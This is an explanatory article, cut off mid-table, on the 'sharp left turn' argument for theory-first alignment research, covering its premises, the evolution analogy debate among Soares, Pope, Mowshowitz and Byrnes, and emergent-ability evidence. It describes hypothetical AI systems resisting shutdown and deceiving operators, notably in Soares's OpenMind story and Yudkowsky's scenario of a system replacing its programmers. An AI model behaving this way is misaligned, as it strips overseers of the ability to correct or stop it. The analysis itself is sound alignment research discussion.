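# Sharp Capability Generalization as an Argument for Theory-First Alignment Research

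## The argument and its premises

Sharp capability generalization is a hypothesized event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system trained on a limited range of tasks quickly becomes able to perform well in many areas it was not trained for. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, expect such an event and expect the system's good behavior to break down when it happens. The Alignment Forum, a website that carries much of the field's discussion, defines the scenario this way in its *Sharp Left Turn* entry. The researcher Nate Soares introduced the name "sharp left turn" in 2022.

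Some researchers conclude from this expectation that the field should look first for general principles that would also hold for a far more capable system. They reason that if the methods developers tune on existing systems will stop working when the danger is greatest, more tuning will help little. The argument depends on the distinction between capabilities and alignment. Capabilities are what a system can do, whatever its aims, while alignment is the degree to which its aims and behavior match what its developers intend.

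### How developers train a system

Most general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a learning algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and that the network's ways of representing the world emerge from this process. Nobody writes the rules the network uses to translate a sentence or find a bug in a program.

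The usual algorithm is gradient descent. Developers choose a loss function L, which returns a high number for bad outputs and a low number for good ones. The outputs depend on the weights w, so the loss does too, and calculus yields the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The algorithm then moves every weight a small step downhill:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here ∇L is the list of slopes, called the gradient, and η is the step size. A large training run repeats the step millions of times over billions of weights.

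Training begins with pre-training, in which developers run the network over a very large body of text, images or audio. A language model learns here to predict what comes next in a text. Post-training then shapes the resulting base model for use. Developers may continue training on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward some outputs and penalize others (reinforcement learning). The reward can come from human ratings, which are commonly used to make a model helpful and inoffensive, or from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers can therefore use the same procedure to raise capabilities, by rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and to shape alignment, by rewarding well-judged refusals. In both cases, the only change inside the network is to its weights.

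A trained system's generalization is how it behaves on inputs and tasks unlike those in its training. The training data alone cannot determine this. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), points out that infinitely many functions match the same data and differ elsewhere. For example, suppose a system answers 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3. It may have learned f(x) = x or g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which gives the same three answers. Given a 4, f returns 4 and g returns 10. Which rule a real network learns depends on its architecture, the training algorithm, the order of the data and other design choices, which together make up its inductive bias.

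The difference appears only when somebody presents a 4. A distribution shift is a change between the situations a system is trained on and those it later encounters, and practically every system in public use undergoes some.

### Testing techniques or looking for principles

Empirical alignment research develops and tests alignment techniques on existing AI systems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is a recent example. It starts from the worry that models trained on internet text, which contains many descriptions of malicious AI, may come to behave like the AI described there. Researchers can investigate the title's question experimentally by training a model between pre-training and post-training and measuring how widely the effect carries over.

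Theory-first research seeks general principles of agents, goals or learning before relying on techniques tuned on existing systems. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* describes a group of people who think substantive progress on alignment is unlikely until someone answers basic questions about agency, such as what it means for a part of the world to optimize something, or how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the daily work as reading mathematics books, pacing around, trying to state and prove theorems, and never feeling the need to run an experiment. Altair's reason is that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and current models do not display the phenomenon that the theory is about. He cites as a precedent Alan Turing's 1936 work on computation, which Turing did without waiting for experiments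 with machines.

Some theory is more closely tied to actual AI systems than Altair's. UK AISI wants a theory of training that could predict the outcome of a training run from a few measurable quantities. Whether the argument from sharp generalization favors this kind of theory or Altair's is a separate question from whether it favors theory at all.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and the OpenMind example

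The argument took its present form in the summer of 2022. That June, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a long record of mathematical work on idealized agents. Several items on the list concern generalization. Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethally dangerous things and penalizing the results, so they have to train it under safe conditions and rely on its good behavior carrying over to dangerous ones, across a large distribution shift. An increase in the system's own intelligence can also cause such a shift, even if the world around it stays the same. A more intelligent system has new options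 and new ways of thinking about them, so it meets situations that its weaker predecessor never met.

Yudkowsky adds that fast gains in capability seem likely, and that they may cause many of the conditions alignment depended on to fail at about the same time. He attributes most of the lethality to having to succeed on the "first critical try". With unlimited retries, people would eventually find out what works, as they do in other sciences, but nobody can retry after a failure that kills everyone. The later debate centered on one sentence in the list: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

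Soares, who then led MIRI, took up that point about ten days later, on 15 June, in *A central AI alignment problem*. He illustrates it with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains its AI systems in many video games and simulated environments and finds it easy to make them pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. The team also trains them to let "operator-designated" characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for having a low impact. It gives them moral dilemmas, including whether to poison an operator's opponent, and they learn the right answers as readily as anything else. The team concludes that it got lucky and that alignment was easy.

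Then one system's capabilities begin to extend far beyond its training. Some of what OpenMind taught it carries over. For example, the team had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and it still avoids this error because accurate beliefs are useful whatever it is trying to do. But its training to accept shutdown fails, and it starts wanting to avoid being switched off and to deceive its operators where deception helps.

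The story illustrates the kind of failure the argument is about. It provides no evidence that such a failure would happen, because Soares stipulates the outcome. OpenMind did not neglect safety, and its tests all came out well. But the tests covered only situations in which a system that would always accept shutdown behaves the same as one that would accept it only while weak, much as f and g agree on the first three numbers.

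Good alignment results before the jump are therefore weak evidence of alignment after it. Soares predicts that systems will improve on various alignment measures beforehand and that this will create a false sense of security. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) has since reported that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' specifications, though it judges the improvement too small for the rising stakes. Under Soares's model, one would expect this improvement whether or not a sharp left turn lies ahead.

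Soares himself raises the objection that nothing could count against his view, and he concedes part of it. He calls it an inconvenient property of the model that skeptics are liable to stay skeptical until too late. Two things could still change his mind beforehand: a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined the model, or seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He does not specify the thresholds but hopes to recognize them when he sees them, so the prediction is testable in principle but very hard for anyone else to test.

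### Five premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the route from Yudkowsky's sentence to a research program has five premises.

1. Capabilities will generalize far: at some point an AI system will perform well in many domains remote from its training.
2. They will do so abruptly, in a jump across many domains at once that is large relative to the earlier trend.
3. Alignment will not follow: the intended aims and behavior will not extend to the new domains along with the skills.
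4. Alignment techniques that developers tuned on earlier systems will fail on the new one, and nobody will be able to repair them in time.
5. A principled theory of agents, goals or learning would still apply.

Therefore, theory deserves priority over further work on techniques for existing systems.

Soares's post argues for premises 1 to 4, but more carefully for some than for others. He argues that alignment will lag behind capabilities because many kinds of training push a system toward the same effective ways of thinking, while nothing comparable pushes it toward the intended goals. He supports the claim that capabilities will generalize abruptly mainly by comparison with human evolution. When he reaches the usual replies, he says he will summarize his position flatly instead of arguing for it.

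Premise 3, that a system's alignment fails to carry over, is easy to confuse with premise 4, that the techniques for aligning it stop working. The first can be true without the second. OpenMind's trained-in acceptance of shutdown might collapse, and the team might then restore it by repeating the same training on the more capable system. Alignment would have failed to carry over even though the technique still worked. To get from the collapse to a disaster, the argument also needs the premise that the old training no longer works on the new system, or that the system leaves the team no opportunity to apply it.

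Later in 2022, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided the scenario into their own set of claims, which correspond to the premises as follows.

| Premise | Claims by Krakovna and colleagues | Marked optional? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities generalize far | Claim 1: capabilities generalize to many domains | No |
| 2. They do so abruptly | Claim 1a: capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time; Claim 1b: they do so in a discrete phase transition, not continuously | Yes, both |
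| 3. Alignment does not follow | No separate claim; contained in Claim 2 | – |
| 4. Techniques fail, with no repair in time | Claim 2: techniques that worked previously fail during the transition; Claim 3: humans cannot intervene to prevent or align the transition | No |
| 5. A theory would still apply | None | – |

A phase transition here is a sudden change in a system's behavior or structure during a gradual increase in training or scale. Under Claim 3, people could fail in two ways. They may not notice the transition, because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, or they may notice it but make too little progress on alignment before it is over.

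Krakovna and colleagues treat Claims 1a and 1b as additions that increase the risk. This is reasonable when describing a threat, since an AI system could become dangerous gradually. The case for putting theory first depends much more on abruptness. If capabilities spread to new domains gradually, developers can do empirical alignment research as people already practice it, watching for small failures in their techniques, adjusting them, and applying the adjusted versions to the next system.

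### Why "far" and "abruptly" are separate claims

"Far" describes how much the new domains differ from the training, and "abruptly" describes how quickly a system masters them. Either can hold without the other. Generalization would be far but gradual if each model in a series handled slightly less familiar work than the one before, until after some years the latest could run a biology laboratory unlike anything in its training. It would be abrupt but not far if a single increase in scale took a model from failing at one type of puzzle to solving nearly all of them, with no improvement at anything else.

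Whether a capability gain is abrupt also depends on what it is measured against. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, relative to increases in computing power, data and research effort. The assumption allows for surprises that are not too large, frequent or general. Approximate continuity is close to a direct denial of premise 2. According to the plan, it lets the company test its safety strategies empirically as capabilities improve, and prepare for the improvements it can foresee without having to prepare for arbitrarily capable systems.

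The assumption is about progress relative to inputs, not calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, research effort itself may multiply within months, and progress that is smooth relative to effort will be abrupt in calendar time. The plan allows for this, with the expectation that AI will by then be assisting with safety work too. But Premise 4 concerns repair "in time", and calendar time matters for the human part of that work. Someone could therefore fully accept approximate continuity and still fear that people will act too late.

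The sharp left turn Soares has in mind is something like an AI gaining intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", of the kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He writes that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version improves it further, is one way this could happen. Humans outstripped other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to redesign them. An objection that shows only that self-improvement will be slow therefore does not refute his claim, though it does remove one route to a jump.

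Alignment may fail suddenly even if capabilities improve smoothly. Yudkowsky notes that some problems may first appear only in fully dangerous conditions, such as when a system detects a real chance to kill and replace its programmers. The system's abilities may have grown steadily for years before that chance becomes good enough for it to act. A defender of theory-first research who gives up premise 2 can use this argument instead, but must then show that researchers cannot safely create the same incentive in advance.

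### From failed techniques to theory

Premises 1 to 4 don't mention theory, so premise 5 needs its own argument. The first four could all be true even if every existing theory also failed at the jump because its idealized agents were too unlike real AI systems. A critic commenting on Altair's essay on *Agent foundations* raises this worry, asking why we should expect a theory of agents to fit the first dangerous AI if it explains nothing about current models or living humans.

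Yudkowsky suggests that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He compares this to the history of neural networks, which for decades used a complicated and fragile function inside each unit until researchers adopted one as simple as max(x, 0), which worked much better. The comparison illustrates his belief that simple and robust solutions exist, but it does not show that theory is the way to find them. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since researchers established that the simpler function worked better by building and training networks.

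Soares's own conclusion is also looser than the one above. In a second post, on 12 July 2022, he reviews other researchers' plans and asks roughly the same question of each, which is whether it would still help after the sharp left turn if it succeeded. He thinks a plan to train AI to be truthful fails this test because it does not explain how truthfulness would survive the jump. Some theoretical work passes, including Wentworth's attempt to find a common mathematical format for concepts, though Soares doubts that it will succeed. But he also endorses more effort on interpretability, the largely experimental study of a network's internal workings, and would count a sufficiently ambitious version of it as an attack on the central problem. He wants more people to work on the generalization problem, using whatever approach they think can address it, and he is not asking for proofs of safety,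 a goal he calls silly.

The case for prioritizing theory also depends on how quickly theory can progress. In the same survey, Soares estimated that research of the kind MIRI supported would, at the pace of the preceding decade, need about a century to produce an understanding of minds sufficient to align them. He hoped that early breakthroughs might shorten that time, or that with fifty people trying instead of three to six, one of them would find an insight that leads to solving the whole problem.

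## Why capabilities might jump, and what human evolution shows

Researchers have proposed four main mechanisms by which capabilities might generalize far (premise 1) and abruptly (premise 2). Some of them would support only the first premise, and others only the second.

### Four possible mechanisms

Soares believes that effective thinking has a general core, an "attractor well" that training tends to fall into. He thinks a simple structure underlies the lessons common to many kinds of training, as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about sharing out apples. A child who understands addition and division can handle new combinations of apples and people, as well as nails or money, where a child who had only memorized answers about apples would be lost. Yudkowsky adds that training would find the core because a system with a faulty way of forming beliefs makes wrong predictions,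 which raise the loss, and gradient descent then corrects the fault.

A core of this kind would explain why capabilities generalize far, but not why they do so abruptly, because a network might pick up general methods one at a time over a long training run. A jump requires something more, such as a general method that is useless until nearly complete and then beats all the special-purpose tricks it replaces. Still, Soares thinks a system need not slide very far into the well to become dangerous, since humans are nowhere near ideal reasoners.

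A system might also learn by means other than gradient descent. In ordinary training, it improves only when the algorithm changes its weights, so developers control the pace. A system that writes notes for its own later use, or searches for better ways to prompt itself, can keep improving between updates. Krakovna and colleagues describe a model whose developers give it a memory. Its knowledge grows until it passes a critical point, and the alignment methods appear to work until then. Withholding the memory may not prevent this. If people act on what the system writes, its later inputs will contain traces of its earlier outputs, which it can use as a form of memory. Krakovna and colleagues also imagine an input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field, that lets a system do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it previously needed for a day's.

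Lacking one skill can hold back many others. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a system completes nine of them with 95 percent reliability but the tenth only 1 percent of the time. It finishes about 0.6 percent of its projects. If it then learns the tenth step as well as the others, it finishes about 60 percent. If projects in many fields need the same missing skill, performance rises in all of them together, even though every other skill improved slowly and visibly. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the missing skill could be situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of how its developers train and use it. This mechanism explains well why a jump would be abrupt, but how far the new capabilities reach depends on what the system could already almost do.

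AI systems may also take over AI research. Suppose they contribute 1 percent as much research as humans do, and their contribution doubles every six months while the human contribution stays constant. After three years, they contribute 64 percent as much as humans, and total research has grown by only about two-thirds. Eighteen months later, they contribute five times as much as humans, and total research is six times what it was at the start. This example assumes a constant doubling time, but in a real feedback loop it would probably shrink because better systems do better research, and total research would then accelerate more sharply.

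All four mechanisms are conjectures about what could happen. The usual example of a jump that did happen is the human species.

### The comparison with human evolution

Natural selection had been shaping animals for hundreds of millions of years when it produced humans, and Soares points out that life on Earth then improved sharply on measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. Human genes did not have to change for each new achievement; people reached the Moon without first evolving to be better rocket engineers. In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, and human thought to whatever develops inside a network. The worry is that what develops inside the network will likewise gain abilities much faster than gradient descent could have built them in.

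The other half concerns aims. An animal's inclusive genetic fitness is its success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives that carry the same genes. Selection favored hunger and sexual desire because animals that had them left more descendants. Apes could not have consciously pursued fitness, since they had no concept of it. Humans have the concept but did not adopt the goal. They invented contraception, which lets them satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about their genes.

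Yudkowsky argues that human behavior diverged from reproductive fitness late, long after farming began, when people acquired a great deal of technology in one burst and many of the conditions that had tied their behavior to reproduction stopped holding at about the same time. Until then, an observer who checked on humanity every thousand years would have seen a long run of reassuring results.

The half about abilities supports premises 1 and 2, and the half about aims supports premise 3, that alignment does not follow. Critics have attacked the two halves on different grounds.

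### Pope's objection

The best-known criticism of the comparison is Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. Pope accepts that human capabilities jumped sharply, but argues that the jump had a specific cause that is absent from AI development.

Consider an ordinary animal species. Each animal learns throughout its life, and when it dies everything it has learned is lost. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes the mix of genes slightly. Humans also learn and die, but they hand on part of what they learned through speech, teaching and example. Pope estimates how much difference this makes. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, then one person's brain makes

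2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

in the time that selection takes to make one. He rounds this to 1.2 billion. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture, that still leaves more than 100,000 updates for each genetic one. Culture would then advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes, and Pope thinks this is conservative because a single brain update probably gathers more information than a single round of selection.

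On this account, brains improved smoothly with size and efficiency, as they had for a long time, rather than suddenly becoming general. The improvement mattered little while what people learned was lost when they died. Once people could build on their predecessors' knowledge, a huge amount of learning that had been going to waste began to accumulate, a change that could happen only once.

Pope finds no similar waste in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into a single large run, rather than running billions of learning steps inside a model, deleting it, and then making one small adjustment to its design. For GPT-4, OpenAI worked out settings on small models and could predict some of the large model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computing power as the final run.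 Researchers have also tried training methods with an inner and an outer loop. One used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner loop than in the outer one, but later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation. Developers do train each new model from scratch, which wastes the computation that went into the old one. But each leading model uses several times the computing power of its predecessor, so recovering that waste would bring only a modest gain, far less than a factor of 100,000.

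The arithmetic is rougher than it looks, because it counts updates rather than useful knowledge. Most of what a person learns in 20 years, such as how to walk and talk, their parents had already learned. The calculation also measures how much learning was available to pass on, but not how quickly people began passing it on. If f is the fraction of learning that people pass on, culture outpaces genes by a factor of 1.26 billion × f, which is about 1,260 even when f is one in a million. The jump would have been sudden only if f rose quickly from almost nothing, and Pope's figures do not show that it did.

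Pope has a separate objection to the half about aims. The comparison treats people as if selection had trained them on the African savanna and then released them into the modern world, but each person's brain starts learning at birth, from the rewards and experiences of its own time. An ancient human and a modern one are therefore more like two training runs on different data than like one system before and after a distribution shift. We should expect them to behave differently, and we can learn little from that difference about how one trained AI system will behave in new circumstances.

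### Is the human case still evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, imagines a history in which civilization took millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout, and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that such a history would surely make us less worried about AI, so our actual history must make us somewhat more worried.

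Pope's answer to Mowshowitz sets the disagreement out in probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that learning systems have some general tendency to jump, whatever their details, and let J be the human jump. Then

new odds of G = old odds of G × P(J given G) / P(J given not G).

Soares's comparison strongly supports G if J was nearly certain given G and very unlikely otherwise, because the fraction is then large. Pope holds that J was nearly certain either way, since the cultural bottleneck would have produced it without any general tendency. If he is right, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Mowshowitz's alternative history would do little to persuade someone who agrees with Pope, because they already consider that history almost impossible.

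The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how sure one is that the bottleneck suffices. Suppose someone gives G a 20 percent chance and regards J as certain if G is true. If they are 80 percent confident that the human jump would have happened without G, the human case raises their probability of G to about 24 percent. If they are only 50 percent confident, it raises it to 33 percent. Mowshowitz is right that this is more than nothing, but neither result is close to establishing premise 2.

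Jan Kulveit, another critic of Pope, gives reasons for being less confident about the bottleneck. Long before humans existed, animals had many ways of passing on more than genes, including imitation, parental teaching and lasting changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In certain regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Kulveit sees these as a substantial capacity for learning by copying. If passing on more learning was so valuable and the means already existed, it seems odd that no species before humans took advantage of it.

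A defender of Pope can reply that copying is not the same as accumulating. A beaver's dam helps its young, but beavers do not build better dams with each generation. This reply seems right, but it changes the explanation by making the decisive step the ability to improve on inherited knowledge. Being able to pass on more knowledge is only part of that.

Kulveit suggests an alternative: culture is a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and compete. To show how this could produce a jump, Kulveit imagines a world where reciting a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that raises a creature's fitness by 50 percent. The creature's ancestors could have been well able to copy such a string for ages, but nothing would have happened until one of them stumbled on it. Nobody knows whether human prehistory was more like this or more like Pope's widening channel. That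 uncertainty weakens both Pope's claim to have explained the jump away and any confident prediction that AI will repeat it.

Pope allows that AI systems could cause very fast progress by doing AI research or seeking out new training data. Mowshowitz thinks both closely resemble what humans did when they learned to teach one another. He also doubts that the factor of 100,000 matters. Human prehistory lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while farming has lasted millennia and industry centuries. He would consider the change sharp enough if AI went from assisting researchers to vastly exceeding them within a few years.

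### Did humans really abandon fitness?

The claim about aims is also disputed. Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) defends it with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. A being that cared only about genetic fitness would be delighted, but almost everyone would be appalled. In another, your children can move their minds into silicon and leave their genomes behind. Most parents would go on loving them. Soares accepts that people care about their children, but argues that this care is different from genetic fitness and that the two diverge as people gain more power over their circumstances.

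Few participants disagree that far. A comment on the essay notes that in the late 1980s evolutionary psychologists stopped viewing animals as fitness maximizers. They instead see animals as having separate adaptations for eating, mating, protecting offspring and so on, each of which tended to raise fitness in the environment where it evolved.

Kaj Sotala, a critic of the standard comparison, disputes the premise that evolution trained humans for fitness at all. Selection favors particular traits, and the traits change with the circumstances. Dark peppered moths did well when soot blackened English cities, and light ones did well again when the air cleared. Fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait, much as a score in a breeding program measures how strongly the breeder favors light wings. The useful question is then whether people still have the traits that selection favored,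 and they mostly do. They still want sex, and most of them still want children. In a 2022 survey, only 22 percent of respondents neither had children nor wanted them. Contraception is also less of a break with the past than it seems, because foraging peoples long ago kept their families small through infanticide and neglect. Sotala concludes that an AI trained steadily toward one target might keep to it better than humans, who inherited competing desires.

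In the discussion that followed, Sotala separated two versions of the comparison. In the weaker version, a trained drive persists when circumstances change but may no longer have the effects that led selection or a developer to favor it. Sotala accepts this. In the stronger version, the resulting behavior will by default depart unrecognizably far from the original purpose, and Sotala sees no support for this in the human record. The distinction matters because the weaker version is enough to show that good behavior in one setting does not guarantee good behavior in another, but Premise 3 requires something closer to the stronger version.

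Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) goes further and counts humans as an alignment success. If success is measured by the number of copies of a species' genes, humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape. If intelligence commonly destroyed the drive to reproduce, we might expect to find ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out because they had too few children, but nobody has found any. Cannell admits that the observation has a slight selection bias, since we could not observe a history in which our own ancestors died out.

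A commenter objects that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than raising the total number of genes. A gene that gives each carrier slightly more offspring, but slightly lowers the whole species' fertility with every copy, will spread even if it drives the species to extinction. By this standard, the size of the human population does not measure how well human aims match what selection favored.

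In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace instead uses a broader measure of evolutionary success. Selection in the widest sense favors whatever tends to go on existing, and humanity may do extremely well by that measure if it spreads to other stars. Commenters objected that this repeats an old mistake, since selection does not generally favor what is good for a whole group. They also objected that survival is useful for almost any purpose, so a species that survives for a very long time need not have inherited survival as its aim. The second objection matters more for AI, because being good at staying in existence would not make a system aligned and might make it considerably more dangerous.

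Much of this dispute depends on what evolution was "for", which no fact settles, because natural selection had no intentions that people could have followed or violated. An AI developer does have intentions, so a better comparison would include someone with intentions too.

### Byrnes's designer

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons. He instead imagines a designer called Ev, who sets out 100,000 years ago to create humans with high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a brain that learns during life and a set of innate drives that act as its reward signal. Pain discourages injury, and a sweet taste encourages eating when food is scarce. Ev tests the design in Africa, makes some adjustments, and leaves.

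When Ev returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream, playing video games and taking drugs to suppress the appetite Ev gave them. Their drives still work as designed, but people have filled the world with things Ev never considered, and the drives now lead to behavior Ev would not have predicted. In the test environment, Ev had gotten people to act in ways that promoted fitness without making them want fitness. That omission became serious only as people gained the power to remake their surroundings. The story doesn't specify Ev's original goal in enough detail to settle whether Ev should be pleased. For example, if humans one day replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, Ev might consider that a success or a disaster. Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised, and that AI developers may be too.

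In this version, human learning during life corresponds to AI training, and Ev's design work corresponds to the work of programmers. Pope's objection depends on a two-level process in which learners die and lose everything, so it doesn't apply here. Pope had already rejected such repairs in his answer to Mowshowitz, because programmers choose their methods for quite different reasons than evolution "chooses" anything. That would be a strong reply if Ev were meant as evidence, but the story is fictional and serves as an illustration. The argument depends on a separate claim about the kind of learning that let humans change their world so much.

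### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes uses the term "open-ended autonomous learning" for a system's ability to keep producing, judging and building up new knowledge without people supplying it. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data.

Byrnes breaks the process into three parts. Generation produces and spreads new ideas, selection keeps the true or useful ones, and accumulation makes those the starting point for the next round. He thinks Pope's account of culture deals only with generation. Language models do share the human ability to absorb ideas in bulk, since they learn from an immense body of human writing. An AI that could also judge new ideas and build on the good ones might go as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge goes beyond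 ancient Egypt's.

Selection is the hard part in most fields. The chess program AlphaZero could improve by playing itself because the rules always determine who won. Mathematics has proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. Law, military strategy and moral philosophy have no comparable check. But humans developed most of mathematics before proof assistants existed, using a trained sense of which ideas were plausible and fit together. Byrnes calls this sense discernment and thinks it can work in any domain.

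Pope and Byrnes disagree about how much a system can improve by judging its own work. Pope, as Byrnes quotes him, holds that a system can teach itself in a domain if it is better at recognizing good work than at producing it. It does this by generating many attempts, scoring them, and training on the best. Pope expects the process to stall in most domains, because the scores will eventually diverge from real quality and further training will only improve the scores. Further progress would then require new experiments. Byrnes answers that judgment itself improves with use, even without external feedback. People who spend years on mathematics become better at telling which ideas are worth pursuing. Science does require experiments, but some researchers learn far more from each measurement than others do, and much can still be learned from published data that nobody has analyzed well. The number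 of experiments an AI had run would therefore be a poor measure of how far it had gone beyond human knowledge.

Unlike the disagreement about prehistory, this one can be tested. Researchers could give a system a fixed body of data from a field where answers can't be checked automatically, let it work alone for a long time, and have experts judge whether its ideas keep improving or drift into confident nonsense. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that public models did not have the full process to any significant degree, because what they worked out in one conversation did not lastingly change what they knew. Whether the systems of 2026 still lack it has to be judged from the record of recent progress.

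Autonomous learning is also distinct from two more familiar sources of progress: larger models and AI systems that design better AI systems. One commenter argued that progress should be gradual, citing Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pre-training rises with the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times more computing power. Byrnes replied that he was not talking about larger models. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. He also did not mean AI systems designing better ones. The human counterpart to that would be early people breeding cleverer children, which is not how civilization came about.

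Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the change from systems without open-ended autonomous learning to systems with it. This could come from one training run with a better method, but he would bet on a more gradual change, perhaps over a couple of years. He thinks even a gradual change would matter, because each discovery such a system makes causes a new distribution shift and leads to further discoveries. Ev would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years, because the process continues after culture begins. Alignment training would have to hold through repeated shifts, including many that no developer had foreseen.

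A two-year transition would also give people time to respond, so Byrnes's argument depends heavily on his further claim that they will probably waste it. That is a judgment about companies and governments, and nothing in his account of learning supports it. The biggest difference between Ev and a real developer, which Byrnes points out, is that Ev walked away for 100,000 years, while a developer can keep watching. How much watching helps depends on whether people can still follow what the system is doing.

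### What remains without evolution

Without the evolution comparison, the idea of a general core loses the most support. Human generality was the main evidence that such a core exists and that a learning process can reach it unaided. Pope's rival explanation is that people became competent in so many fields because science kept widening the range of things they could learn from. If he is right, broad competence comes from broad experience, and there is no reason to expect it to appear suddenly without that experience. The remaining argument, that the same habits of thought help with many tasks, is a reasonable one for premise 1 but gives little support to premise 2.

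The missing-skill mechanism doesn't rely on evidence from human evolution. It follows from the fact that the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of success at each step, so a sudden gain on one kind of work is unsurprising. For capabilities to jump across many domains, the same missing skill would have to be holding all of them back, and researchers would need empirical evidence of that because it can't be deduced from the arithmetic.

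Byrnes's version of the argument from learning outside gradient descent holds up. Human science shows that learners who can generate, judge and accumulate ideas can get very far from where they started, whatever one thinks about natural selection. This makes premise 1 more plausible for any AI that can do all three. The speed is uncertain, because a system might acquire good judgment one field at a time. Developers would probably also notice the change, since they have to decide to give a system lasting memory or the ability to train on its own conclusions.

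AI doing AI research has the broadest support as a cause of a jump, since even Pope accepts it as a possible route to very fast progress. He expects the jump to be easier to manage than the human one, and also milder, because there is no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on. Researchers can already study how AI contributes to research and how systems learn from data they have gathered themselves. Mowshowitz grants that there may be time for such experiments, at least for a while, but objects that they help only if their results still apply to much more capable systems. Someone who rejects the evolution comparison completely and accepts that any jump will take months or years therefore still faces the question raised by premises 3 and 4.

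## Whether AI progress has been smooth or sudden

Under Premise 2, capabilities will jump far above the earlier trend in many domains at once. Since 2022, researchers have looked for smaller jumps in language models, first on individual tests and more recently in the overall pace of progress.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Wei, Tay and colleagues compared models by the computation used to train them, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice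 exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better.

Experts could misread a model's failure on a test as permanent. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and they suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and several times more computation. Wei and colleagues concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. However, the points on their graphs are far apart. The two PaLM models on either side of the jump differ about tenfold in training computation, with no model in between to show whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually.

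Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates the sudden jumps in measured ability. Suppose a model has to write a 20-token answer, where a token is a word or part of one, and gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only for a perfect answer, which has probability p^20.

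| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
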